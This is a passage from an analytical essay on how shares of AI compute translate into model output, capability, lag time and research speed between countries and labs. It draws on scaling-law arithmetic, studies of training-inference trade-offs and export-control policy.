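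The same arithmetic applies within a country. American compute is divided among several companies that train separate models. If five American companies each held 18% of the world's compute and one Chinese developer held the other 10%, the American companies together would produce about 16 times as much as the Chinese developer at *c* = 1. A single American project with the same total compute would produce 81 times as much. A joint project like the one MacAskill drafted would therefore increase its members' output without any new chips. If the Chinese 10% were also split evenly among five companies, the ratio would return to 81 to 1.

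### When both sides run the same model

These results all depend on each side training its own model. If both sides instead run the same model, perhaps because its developer has published the weights, each side's output is g(T) multiplied by its own inference compute, where g(T) is the same for both. A side with 10% of the inference compute then produces 10% of the output, whatever the value of *c*.

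The smaller holder does even better if it leaves all the training to the leader. In the earlier example, where the leader spends half of its 90% on training, the smaller holder produces 18% of the combined output.

A follower can also benefit from a free model that is weaker than the leader's best. At *c* = 1, a follower that trains its own model uses 5 units for training and 5 for inference. With a free model it can use all 10 units for inference, so it produces more if the free model took more than 2.5 units to train. That is half of what the follower would have used for training and an eighteenth of what the leader uses.

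Good free models exist. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined usage data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. This is a strong reason to doubt that a developer with little compute must bear the full penalty in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. At *c* = 1, Anthropic would have more than 100 times the output of the two Chinese developers, even if they pooled their chips, but only if they learned nothing from anyone else's models.

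Inference compute matters even more if models have to reason for a long time to perform well. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* predicts that a move toward heavier inference would reduce the number of model copies a developer can run at once and somewhat reduce the value of securing model weights. Someone who obtained the weights but had few chips could not do much with them.

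The American rule of November 2026 on remote access restricts large training clusters more than scattered inference. If *c* is high and Chinese companies have to train their own models, the rule restricts the more valuable use of chips. If they can run good open models, the rule does not affect most of their output.

### How far inference can replace training

One step in the derivation sets *x* equal to *T*. For a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, this means replacing the entire training run with a single calculation and making up the difference with inference, which is absurd. Real techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other work only over a limited range. Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed these techniques in 2023, and Epoch AI reproduces their estimates. Dividing the range in inference compute by the range in training compute, both measured in orders of magnitude, gives an implied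 value of *c*.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times | 0.6 |
| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 40 times | 40 times | 1 |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained model) | about 10 times | about 10 times | 1 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 1.45 |
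| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 2 |

Developers can combine some of these techniques to extend the range, but Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this still covers only a few powers of ten. They argue that a limited trade-off is enough for increasing returns if it holds while the ratio of training to inference stays between two fixed bounds, because a developer can grow in alternating steps.

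Suppose *c* = 1 and the trade-off works only while training compute is between one and four times inference compute. A developer starts with 2 units of training compute and 0.5 of inference compute, a ratio of 4. It first quadruples inference compute to 2 units by running more copies, which quadruples output and lowers the ratio to 1. It then uses the trade-off, doubling training compute to 4 units and halving inference compute to 1, which leaves output unchanged and returns the ratio to 4. Both kinds of compute have doubled and output has quadrupled, with the ratio always between 1 and 4.

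In general, if the bounds are k₁ and k₂, each round of steps multiplies both kinds of compute by (k₂/k₁)^(1/(1+c)). The article misprints the exponent as 1 + *c*, but this doesn't affect the argument.

This reply answers the objection, but it depends on the separate assumption that *c* stays the same as training runs grow. The limited range matters less for the splits that governments discuss. Two holders with 10% and 90% of the compute differ by a factor of nine, and most of the techniques above cover at least that range of training compute. The formula is therefore more trustworthy for a 10% share than for a 0.1% share, where training runs would differ a thousandfold.

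Each unit of output also needs some minimum amount of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. No model can produce an original token with less than about one calculation, but if output kept growing faster than compute, the compute per token would eventually fall below that. Increasing returns therefore stop after some number of doublings. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that for each kind of task there is some amount of training beyond which further training adds nothing useful.

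Such a ceiling helps the smaller holder, because the leader reaches it first. Suppose *c* = 1 and training stops helping at a third of what the leader would otherwise spend. The follower still trains on a ninth of the leader's original amount, so the leader's advantage in useful training falls from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and its advantage in output falls from 81 to 1 to 27 to 1. The leader would respond by moving the wasted training compute into inference, which raises its output advantage to 45 to 1. Once both sides reach the ceiling and stop there, extra chips only run more copies of their models. Output is therefore close to proportional to compute for simple tasks that both sides' models already do with as little compute as possible, and the large disadvantage of a small share is confined to hard tasks.

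### Estimates of the trade-off

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. They rely on the older survey, which mostly covers techniques from before today's reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Work from 2025 and 2026 gives a wide range of values.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most direct recent estimate. It was a fellowship project with the team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that proposed the equal ceilings on training. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the models with more compute reached with 111,300. The paper gives the implied *c* as 1.4, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which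 implies a *c* of about 1.2.

Even 1.2 is probably too high, because it is based on the number of tokens rather than the compute used to generate them. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, which is the standard rule for efficient training, each token from the weaker models takes about a third as much compute, and *c* falls to about 0.7. The comparison also mixes models released at different times, so better methods may explain part of the difference.

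Ruiloba Portilla also found that the trade-off varies by task. OpenAI released two models together, the larger trained with nine times the compute of the smaller. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools in conversation. In every group of models, extra tokens eventually stopped helping.

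The value of *c* may differ between kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared two graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model. He found that a developer has to increase reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the same improvement as from a 100-fold increase in inference, so *c* is about 0.5. For training in general, Ord draws on two earlier studies to estimate that a 100-fold increase is worth a 1,000-fold increase in inference, so *c* is about 1.5. A 10% share of compute would produce 3.6% of the output if *c* is 0.5 and 0.4% if *c* is 1.5.

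Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate rests on slopes estimated from a few data points, and that better methods can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in compute. If that held at the frontier, and the gains from inference stayed the same, *c* for reinforcement learning would be at least 1.

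Ord's account suggests that *c* can also change quickly. When reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, a developer could multiply it by ten and raise total training compute by less than a tenth. By Ord's estimate, this improved performance as much as tripling inference compute, which implies a *c* above 10 for total training compute. *c* falls once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the total. A small holder of compute could make the early gains too, so the formula probably overstated the leader's advantage in those years.

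Other researchers doubt that any constant *c* exists. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, trained small models and let them attempt each question repeatedly. With the same training and inference budgets, a model with 37 million parameters got 58% on a simple reasoning test, and one with 901 million got 18%. The smaller model was trained on far more text for its size, and the inference budget allowed it many more attempts. This is good evidence that a developer gains by planning training and inference together.

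However, the formula that Roberts and colleagues fitted adds separate errors from model size, training data and number of attempts. Extra attempts can reduce only the last of these, and once that error is small, they no longer make up for weak training. How many extra attempts it takes to replace a given amount of training therefore depends on where a developer starts. Roberts and colleagues used only models with under a billion parameters, so the formula may not hold for the largest models.

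Theoretical work suggests the same, but the papers differ on who benefits. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) solves a simplified model in which training makes each later attempt more productive, up to a limit. Below that limit, a better-trained AI model gains more from inference, which would favour the larger compute holder by more than a constant *c* implies. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a model in which inference is the better use of extra compute if the task is fairly easy and the developer can reliably pick out good answers. This advantage shrinks on harder tasks.

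The practical savings can nevertheless be large. In *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo stopped training early and compensated with more inference compute, which saved up to 92% of the training compute at the same accuracy. That figure is the best case, but the technique is useful to a developer that is short of chips and needs to answer only a modest number of questions.

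Values of *c* from about 0.5 to 1.5 all remain plausible, and the right value probably depends on the task. Any positive value makes output grow faster than compute when the sides train separately. But this evidence doesn't show whether a side with a tenth of the compute produces 4% of the output or 0.4%.

### Falling prices

Additional output is worth less if buyers will pay less for each unit. Erdil and Besiroglu set prices aside at the start and say they will return to them, but they don't. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in a later version of their study that the price of a given level of intelligence has already fallen roughly a thousandfold.

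The effect on revenue depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by just over 1% in the short run. If the figure is 1.1%, revenue grows as the 0.09 power of output, so if doubling everyone's compute quadruples output (*c* = 1), total revenue would rise by only 13%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, finds demand even less responsive overall, though some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that people used more tokens in total. Demand could respond more over several years, because companies need time to find uses for cheap AI.

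Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a single seller whose price falls as it sells more tokens and rises with the quality of its model. Quality improves slowly with training compute, in line with the scaling laws. In the most favourable case they allow, buyers' willingness to pay rises in proportion to quality. Even then, their equations imply that ten times the training compute only about doubles revenue, before inference costs. They also calculate that current spending on training makes sense only if willingness to pay is close to this case, so developers are behaving as though better models were worth a great deal.

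Falling prices help the smaller holder if each side sells only in its own market, but not if both sell the same kind of output in one world market. In a world market they face the same price, so a side with 1.2% of the output gets 1.2% of the revenue, however low the price goes. If the two markets are closed and equal in size, and demand in each rises 1.1% for every 1% fall in price, an output ratio of 81 to 1 becomes a revenue ratio of about 1.5 to 1, and the holder with a tenth of the compute earns 40% of the combined revenue. China could therefore keep much of the economic value of AI by reserving its home market for its own developers. It would not gain the same protection in a military contest, where the other side's output counts against it directly.

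Whether output grows faster than compute depends on how output is measured, even before prices are considered. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts the same trade-off with *c* = 1 and still finds diminishing returns, because it measures a model's prediction error and test scores. Erdil and Besiroglu instead count the tasks of a fixed quality that a developer can complete. A developer with nine times its rival's compute could complete 81 times as many of these tasks, even if its best model scored only slightly higher than its rival's.

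## Models of diminishing returns, capability thresholds and time lags

A count of finished tasks measures how much more work the larger holder gets done, but not how much better its best model is. For some purposes, such as finding a flaw in a well-defended computer system, one excellent model can be more useful than any number of copies of a mediocre one. The smaller holder is less far behind in model quality than in finished tasks, because each further improvement in a model takes much more compute than the one before. But that helps only if a small difference between two models makes a small difference to what their owners can do with them.

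### How prediction error falls with compute

Developers measure a language model's basic skill by how well it predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually come next, so better predictions give a lower loss. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

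Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, researchers at MIT, use this scaling law in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, assuming the developer balances model size and data well. The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss.

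A holder with *R* times less compute has a reducible loss *R*^0.155 times as high. With a tenfold gap in compute, the smaller holder's reducible loss is about 1.4 times as high, however much compute the two have. But the absolute gap between their losses shrinks as both holders grow, because both reducible losses fall.

| Leader's training compute | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's, with a tenth of the compute | Gap |
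|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.204 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.043 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.021 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss. If we measured a holder's output as the inverse of its reducible loss, the elasticity of output with respect to compute would be only 0.155, and a holder with 10% of the compute would have about 42% of the combined output.

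### A gap that widens and then closes

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* examines a harder case for the smaller developer. The smaller developer's training budget stays at $1,000 forever, while the leader's starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. The smaller developer's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

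A thousand dollars buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.85. After *t* years the gap is

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

The gap starts at zero and peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the smaller developer. It then shrinks because the leader has already removed most of its reducible loss, while shared progress in hardware and algorithms continues to improve the smaller developer's model. After ten years, the leader spends about $340 million on a training run and the gap is down to 0.09. After twenty years, the gap is about 0.01, but the leader's run would cost over $100 trillion, so the assumed growth has to stop well before then.

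The smaller holder does better than this if its share of compute is fixed. The ratio between the two sides then doesn't grow, so the gap in loss shrinks from the start.

A small gap can still be easy to detect. The paper calculates how much human text an ideal observer, who sees the probabilities each model assigns, needs to tell which of two models predicts better. At 95% confidence, the observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap, which for the smallest gap in the table above is about 126 tokens, or one short paragraph. *AI* (2026), a brief on this work from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, concludes that users will find it increasingly hard to tell cheap models from the best ones. That may be true of people who read the answers, but the difference between the models would still be measurable.

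The paper's own data give mixed support. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best available model with the best one that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, closed quickly. However, a customer who buys cheap tokens benefits from somebody else's training run, so this is evidence about the spread of models rather than what a small stock of chips can produce.

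The three researchers had no compute figures for training budgets, so they used each model's parameter count as a rough substitute. They call these data inconclusive. The gap appeared to be constant or growing. It was largest in 2023 and 2024, whereas under the theory the gap for models of that size should peak around 2027. The argument that small training budgets catch up therefore rests far more on the formula than on observation.

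### What loss leaves out

The formula describes only pretraining, where models converge because they all learn from human text and approach the same minimum loss. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since it can give a model skills that no human text contains. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* acknowledges that its conclusion may not hold for models trained this way.

This concession became more important in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and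 o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much AI progress happens without lower loss. Among open reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, two compute holders could have models with equal loss but very different capabilities.

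Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers adopted reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. The one measure of four that showed no change came from a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The gains from this kind of training may therefore be uneven, and a holder of less compute could match the leader in some fields while falling behind in others.

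OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still thinks that progress in prediction is key to understanding how AI advances. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most other methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that prediction loss is an excellent research tool, but stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Both can be right, because a better base model may make later training more productive, but a comparison of base models would miss whatever each developer then adds.

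Loss is also a poor guide in direct contests. A sprinter who is 1% faster than everyone else wins nearly every race, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* accepts that AI systems may compete in the same way. In competitive games, a player that keeps adding compute can keep extending its lead, at least until both players approach perfect play. An opponent can also search for rare situations that a model handles badly, which hardly affect the model's average loss.

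### Methods that favour large runs

The convergence argument also assumes that better algorithms multiply everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later tested this assumption by training small language models with and without particular innovations and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half.

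The researchers then compared designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Smaller improvements since 2017 helped large and small runs about equally.

The transformer's advantage grows about 63% each time compute grows 4.1-fold, according to the study's estimate. This implies that a run with ten times the compute gains about 2.2 times as much from switching to transformers. Two compute holders who already use transformers have both made this gain, so it doesn't widen today's gap. But if another design appears whose advantage grows with compute, the holder with more compute would benefit more even if both adopted it on the same day.

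The smaller holder would also be less likely to discover a method that helps only in large runs, because such a method can look mediocre, or even harmful, in small experiments. This matters less to a follower that copies the leader's published methods than to one that has to find its own.

These results weaken the case for small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade for runs of 10^16 FLOP, or about 35% a year. If the $1,000 developer's algorithms improved at that rate while the leader's kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the gap in loss would peak at about 0.41 instead of 0.20, and would still be 0.30 after ten years. This is an extreme case, because $1,000 already bought a run 10,000 times larger than 10^16 FLOP. The study's models were also tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and its estimates for modern budgets are extrapolations.

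### Small errors over long tasks

Loss is an average over single tokens, but a useful job can take hundreds of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *t* steps with probability p^*t*. The longest task it can complete with a success rate of *s* is

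H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

As a toy example, suppose that the leader's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the follower's on 1.4%. The loss formula gives this ratio for a tenfold gap in compute, on the questionable assumption that mistakes are proportional to reducible loss.

| Steps in the task | Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98.6% | 1.004 times |
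| 100 | 36.6% | 24.4% | 1.5 times |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.5% | 3.4 times |

A small difference in the success rate per step becomes large over 300 steps. The difference can also create a capability threshold. On a task of 60 steps, the leader succeeds 55% of the time and the follower 43%. If a commander requires better-than-even odds to approve such an operation, only the leader can carry it out.

If a failed attempt does little harm and success is easy to recognise, each side can try again. A leader with nine times the inference compute would then complete about 30 times as many of the 300-step tasks as the follower (9 × 3.4), an elasticity of about 1.55. If the first failure reveals the operation, neither side gets a second attempt.

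Now suppose both sides improve until they make a tenth as many mistakes, with error rates of 0.1% and 0.14% per step. They then succeed at the 300-step task 74% and 66% of the time, so the smaller holder has nearly caught up. But on a 3,000-step task, their success rates are again 5% and 1.5%. The smaller holder catches up on any given task, but the gap reappears on tasks ten times as long. Its share of strategic power therefore depends on whether power comes from being able to do a fixed set of tasks or from doing the hardest tasks that anyone can do.

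*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* includes a similar calculation. It converts loss into a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and treats a task of *p* steps as *p* questions that a model must all answer correctly, so the chance of success is the score raised to the power *p*. The more steps a task has, the longer the leader's advantage lasts. The leader's greatest advantage also shrinks, largely because no model in the data scores above 80%. A model with that score completes a five-step task only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a follower that scores 76%.

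Real models don't make mistakes at a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger models continued correctly for much longer. Mistakes became more frequent once a model's earlier answers contained errors, so the simple formula can overstate how far a model will get. Reasoning models did not show this increase. If a model can notice and correct its mistakes, the formula understates how far it will get.

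In another version of the test, models had to add many numbers in a single answer. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the error rate were constant, these results would imply accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95% per step. These 2025 models would score about the same on an ordinary short test, although GPT-5 could handle tasks five times as long. They differed in training method as well as compute, so we can't infer from this result how much of the difference more chips would produce.

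### From a share of compute to a lag

Another way to express a disadvantage in compute is as time. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's compute and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when g^*t* = *R*, so

lag = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

Gundlach and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and that better algorithms made compute 2.8 times as effective each year. Together, these rates mean effective compute grew about 11.5-fold a year.

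| Compute ratio | Lag at fourfold growth | Lag at twelvefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 2 to 1 | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 to 1 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 to 1 | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |

The lag rises slowly with the compute ratio. Raising the ratio from 10-to-1 to 100-to-1 takes ten times as many chips but only doubles the lag. By this measure, the 2-to-1 limit in the American H200 rule would correspond to a lag of three to six months if it applied to the two countries' total compute.

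The twelvefold column assumes that the follower gets new algorithms as soon as the leader does. If they reach the follower *d* years late, the lag becomes

lag = (ln(*R*) + *d* × ln(2.8)) / ln(*g*)

A delay of six months lengthens the lag by only about two and a half months, because the follower's compute keeps growing while it waits. A follower can shorten the lag by putting an unusually large share of its chips into one training run, which leaves fewer chips for research and inference.

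Slower growth lengthens the lag even if each side's share stays the same. If an agreement froze both sides' compute at a ratio of 10 to 1 and algorithms continued to improve 2.8-fold a year, the follower would need 2.2 years to reach the leader's present level. If the agreement also stopped progress in algorithms, the follower would never reach it. A fixed ratio that seems tolerable during rapid growth could therefore become much harder to accept during a pause.

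Growth may now be faster than these estimates. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. At the new rate, progress that used to take a year takes about seven weeks. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the acceleration came from OpenAI fixing old problems with pretraining and applying two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, the recent rate is a poor guide to future lags. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this.

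A lag can shorten without the capability gap shrinking if progress speeds up. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on an update from the research group METR, reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every 3.5 months among models released in 2025, or roughly tenfold a year. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. A lag of 0.9 years would have meant a threefold gap in task length at the old pace and means an eightfold gap at the new one.

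This is far more than the toy example suggests, where a leader with ten times the compute can complete tasks only 1.4 times as long at the same success rate. The toy example also implies that when effective compute grows twelvefold in a year, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by less than half. It has actually grown tenfold, so mistakes on real tasks must be falling much faster than reducible loss.

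Some of that progress comes from reinforcement learning and other methods that a follower can copy without the leader's compute. If such methods accounted for half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, roughly as Ivanov found for open models, the eightfold gap would shrink to about threefold. A tenfold advantage in compute would then multiply task length by between three and eight, an elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.9. This rough calculation, which combines separate sources, suggests that the quality of the leader's best model rises somewhat less than in proportion to compute. The leader also has the advantage of running more copies.

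### Who reaches a threshold first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance over time. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, which benefits the largest developers too.

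Suppose that a dangerous ability X needs 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and a more dangerous ability Y needs 10^28. The leader now has 10^26, the follower has 10^25, and both grow twelvefold a year. The leader gets X after about 11 months and Y after about 22. The follower gets X after about 22 months, just as the leader gets Y. The follower eventually gets every ability the leader has, but always about 11 months later.

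This pattern depends on Pilz and colleagues' modelling assumptions that developers spend a constant amount, have the same access to better hardware and algorithms, and use only models they train themselves. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which lengthens the lag. Open models and paid access to other developers' models shorten it.

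An eleven-month lag matters most if the leader can use it to do something the follower can't later undo. The first state to automate the search for software flaws could copy its rival's secrets or plant hidden access before the rival can find and repair the same flaws. The lag also matters in ongoing contests. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a marginal speed advantage is enough to take the profit. A trader who reaches last year's best speed gains little if a competitor is already faster.

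The lag matters much less if a capability brings steady benefits that don't depend on being first. A country that gets a better diagnostic model eleven months late loses eleven months of better diagnoses, but foreign patients' earlier access to the model doesn't harm its own patients. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons may also be safe during the lag, provided the new capability doesn't threaten those weapons.

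Some capability thresholds are so low that a state's share of compute hardly affects whether it can reach them. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and they think similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. A thousand H100s can do that many calculations in under two minutes. Any state with a data centre has enough compute to reach such a threshold, whether it has 10% or 0.1% of the world's total.

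The first holder can also use its lead for defence, for example by repairing software before others learn to attack it. Whether this works depends on the field. A leader's model may detect cyberattacks by weaker models well, but even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one designed. A small holder may be unable to defend itself against either threat, and would then depend on the leader's willingness to share its defences.

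A ceiling on performance removes the leader's advantage in quality, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing to their accuracy.

Developers could create a ceiling by agreement. Pachocki proposes common limits, measured partly by perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. If the leader stopped at such a limit, a follower with a tenth of the compute could reach the same loss about eleven months later. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's base models may already be good enough that later training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods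 without using them. A leader that abandoned the limit could then pull ahead very quickly, although rivals might steal the unused methods first.

Leads in method have not always lasted. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares the progress of OpenAI and Anthropic on a general index of capability. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and for a while it held the lead almost alone. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, and it then overtook OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both companies made the same advance in large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart, while others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research. On either explanation, OpenAI sped up about a year before Anthropic but did not stay ahead.

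## Models of compounding in AI research and in economic growth

OpenAI's early lead in reasoning models would have been worth much more if it had let the company improve faster than its rivals from then on. Supporters of export controls often expect a lead in compute to have this effect. CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the most compute can train the best systems, deploy them widely and run the experiments that lead to better methods. It expects these advantages to reinforce one another, making the gap increasingly hard for other countries to close.

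A process can feed on itself without widening a lead in relative terms. Interest on a savings account earns more interest, but two accounts with the same interest rate keep the same ratio forever. The smaller holder's share falls only if the larger holder grows at a higher rate. One formula covers the possibilities:

growth rate = constant × size^*φ*

If φ is 0, both holders grow at the same rate and a 10% share remains a 10% share. If φ is above 0, growth is superexponential, meaning that its rate rises over time. The larger holder then grows faster, and the smaller one's share shrinks towards zero. If φ is below 0, the smaller holder grows faster and catches up. A φ above 0 also makes the elasticity *k* rise over time, so a share of compute that gives a proportional share of strategic power today could give much less in a few years.

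### From chips to AI researchers

AI research is a likely place for such an effect, because a developer with good enough AI systems can use its chips to run AI researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with 10 million H100s that uses a fifth of them this way. Each AI needs about ten H100s, matches the best human researchers and works at 50 times their speed. The company could run 200,000 of them, which would do as much thinking as 10 million people. A rival with the same software and a tenth of the chips could run 20,000.

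Ten times as many researchers don't make ten times as much progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with ordinary production. A country that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. A larger research workforce helps only if someone can divide the research into different tasks, have people or AI systems do them at the same time, and combine the results.

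Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably several times over. Training runs and experiments have the same problem. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one.

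AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can read the same code and experiment logs without years of education. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. These limits favour the holder of fewer chips, because its AI researchers duplicate less of one another's work.

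### Research speed with 3.5 times the compute

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If the two laboratories have equally capable AI, he thinks this advantage may make the American laboratory's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to divide.

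This figure is almost exactly the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87, so the estimate implies an elasticity of about 0.5 between research compute and research speed. If each country pooled all its compute, a compute advantage of 9 to 1 would then give a research advantage of 3 to 1, and the country with a tenth of the compute would do a quarter of the two countries' combined research. This is a rough estimate, not a measurement of two laboratories, and most of the argument that follows depends on it.

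Research speed is a rate, so even a modest advantage in it adds up. If the leader works 1.9 times as fast and neither side copies the other, each year the leader gains another 0.9 years of progress at the follower's pace. The lead grows steadily rather than explosively. Parrack doubts that it would last, because China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing or distilling American models. He puts more weight on chips because spies can't copy them.

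With nine times China's compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, even if both countries had equally good models. Parrack treats nine as a minimum and suggests that the figure could be about 17. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for running AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American laboratories each spent half a unit duplicating the same research, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1.

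Parrack uses this arithmetic to argue that the United States has enough compute to "pace" AI, meaning to run frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI systems. An American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one could match its research speed with about 29% of its chips. If it used twice the Chinese laboratory's research compute, the square-root rule would make it about 1.4 times as fast and leave over 40% of its chips for other work. When the elasticity is low, the leader can hold some chips back from research and lose little speed.

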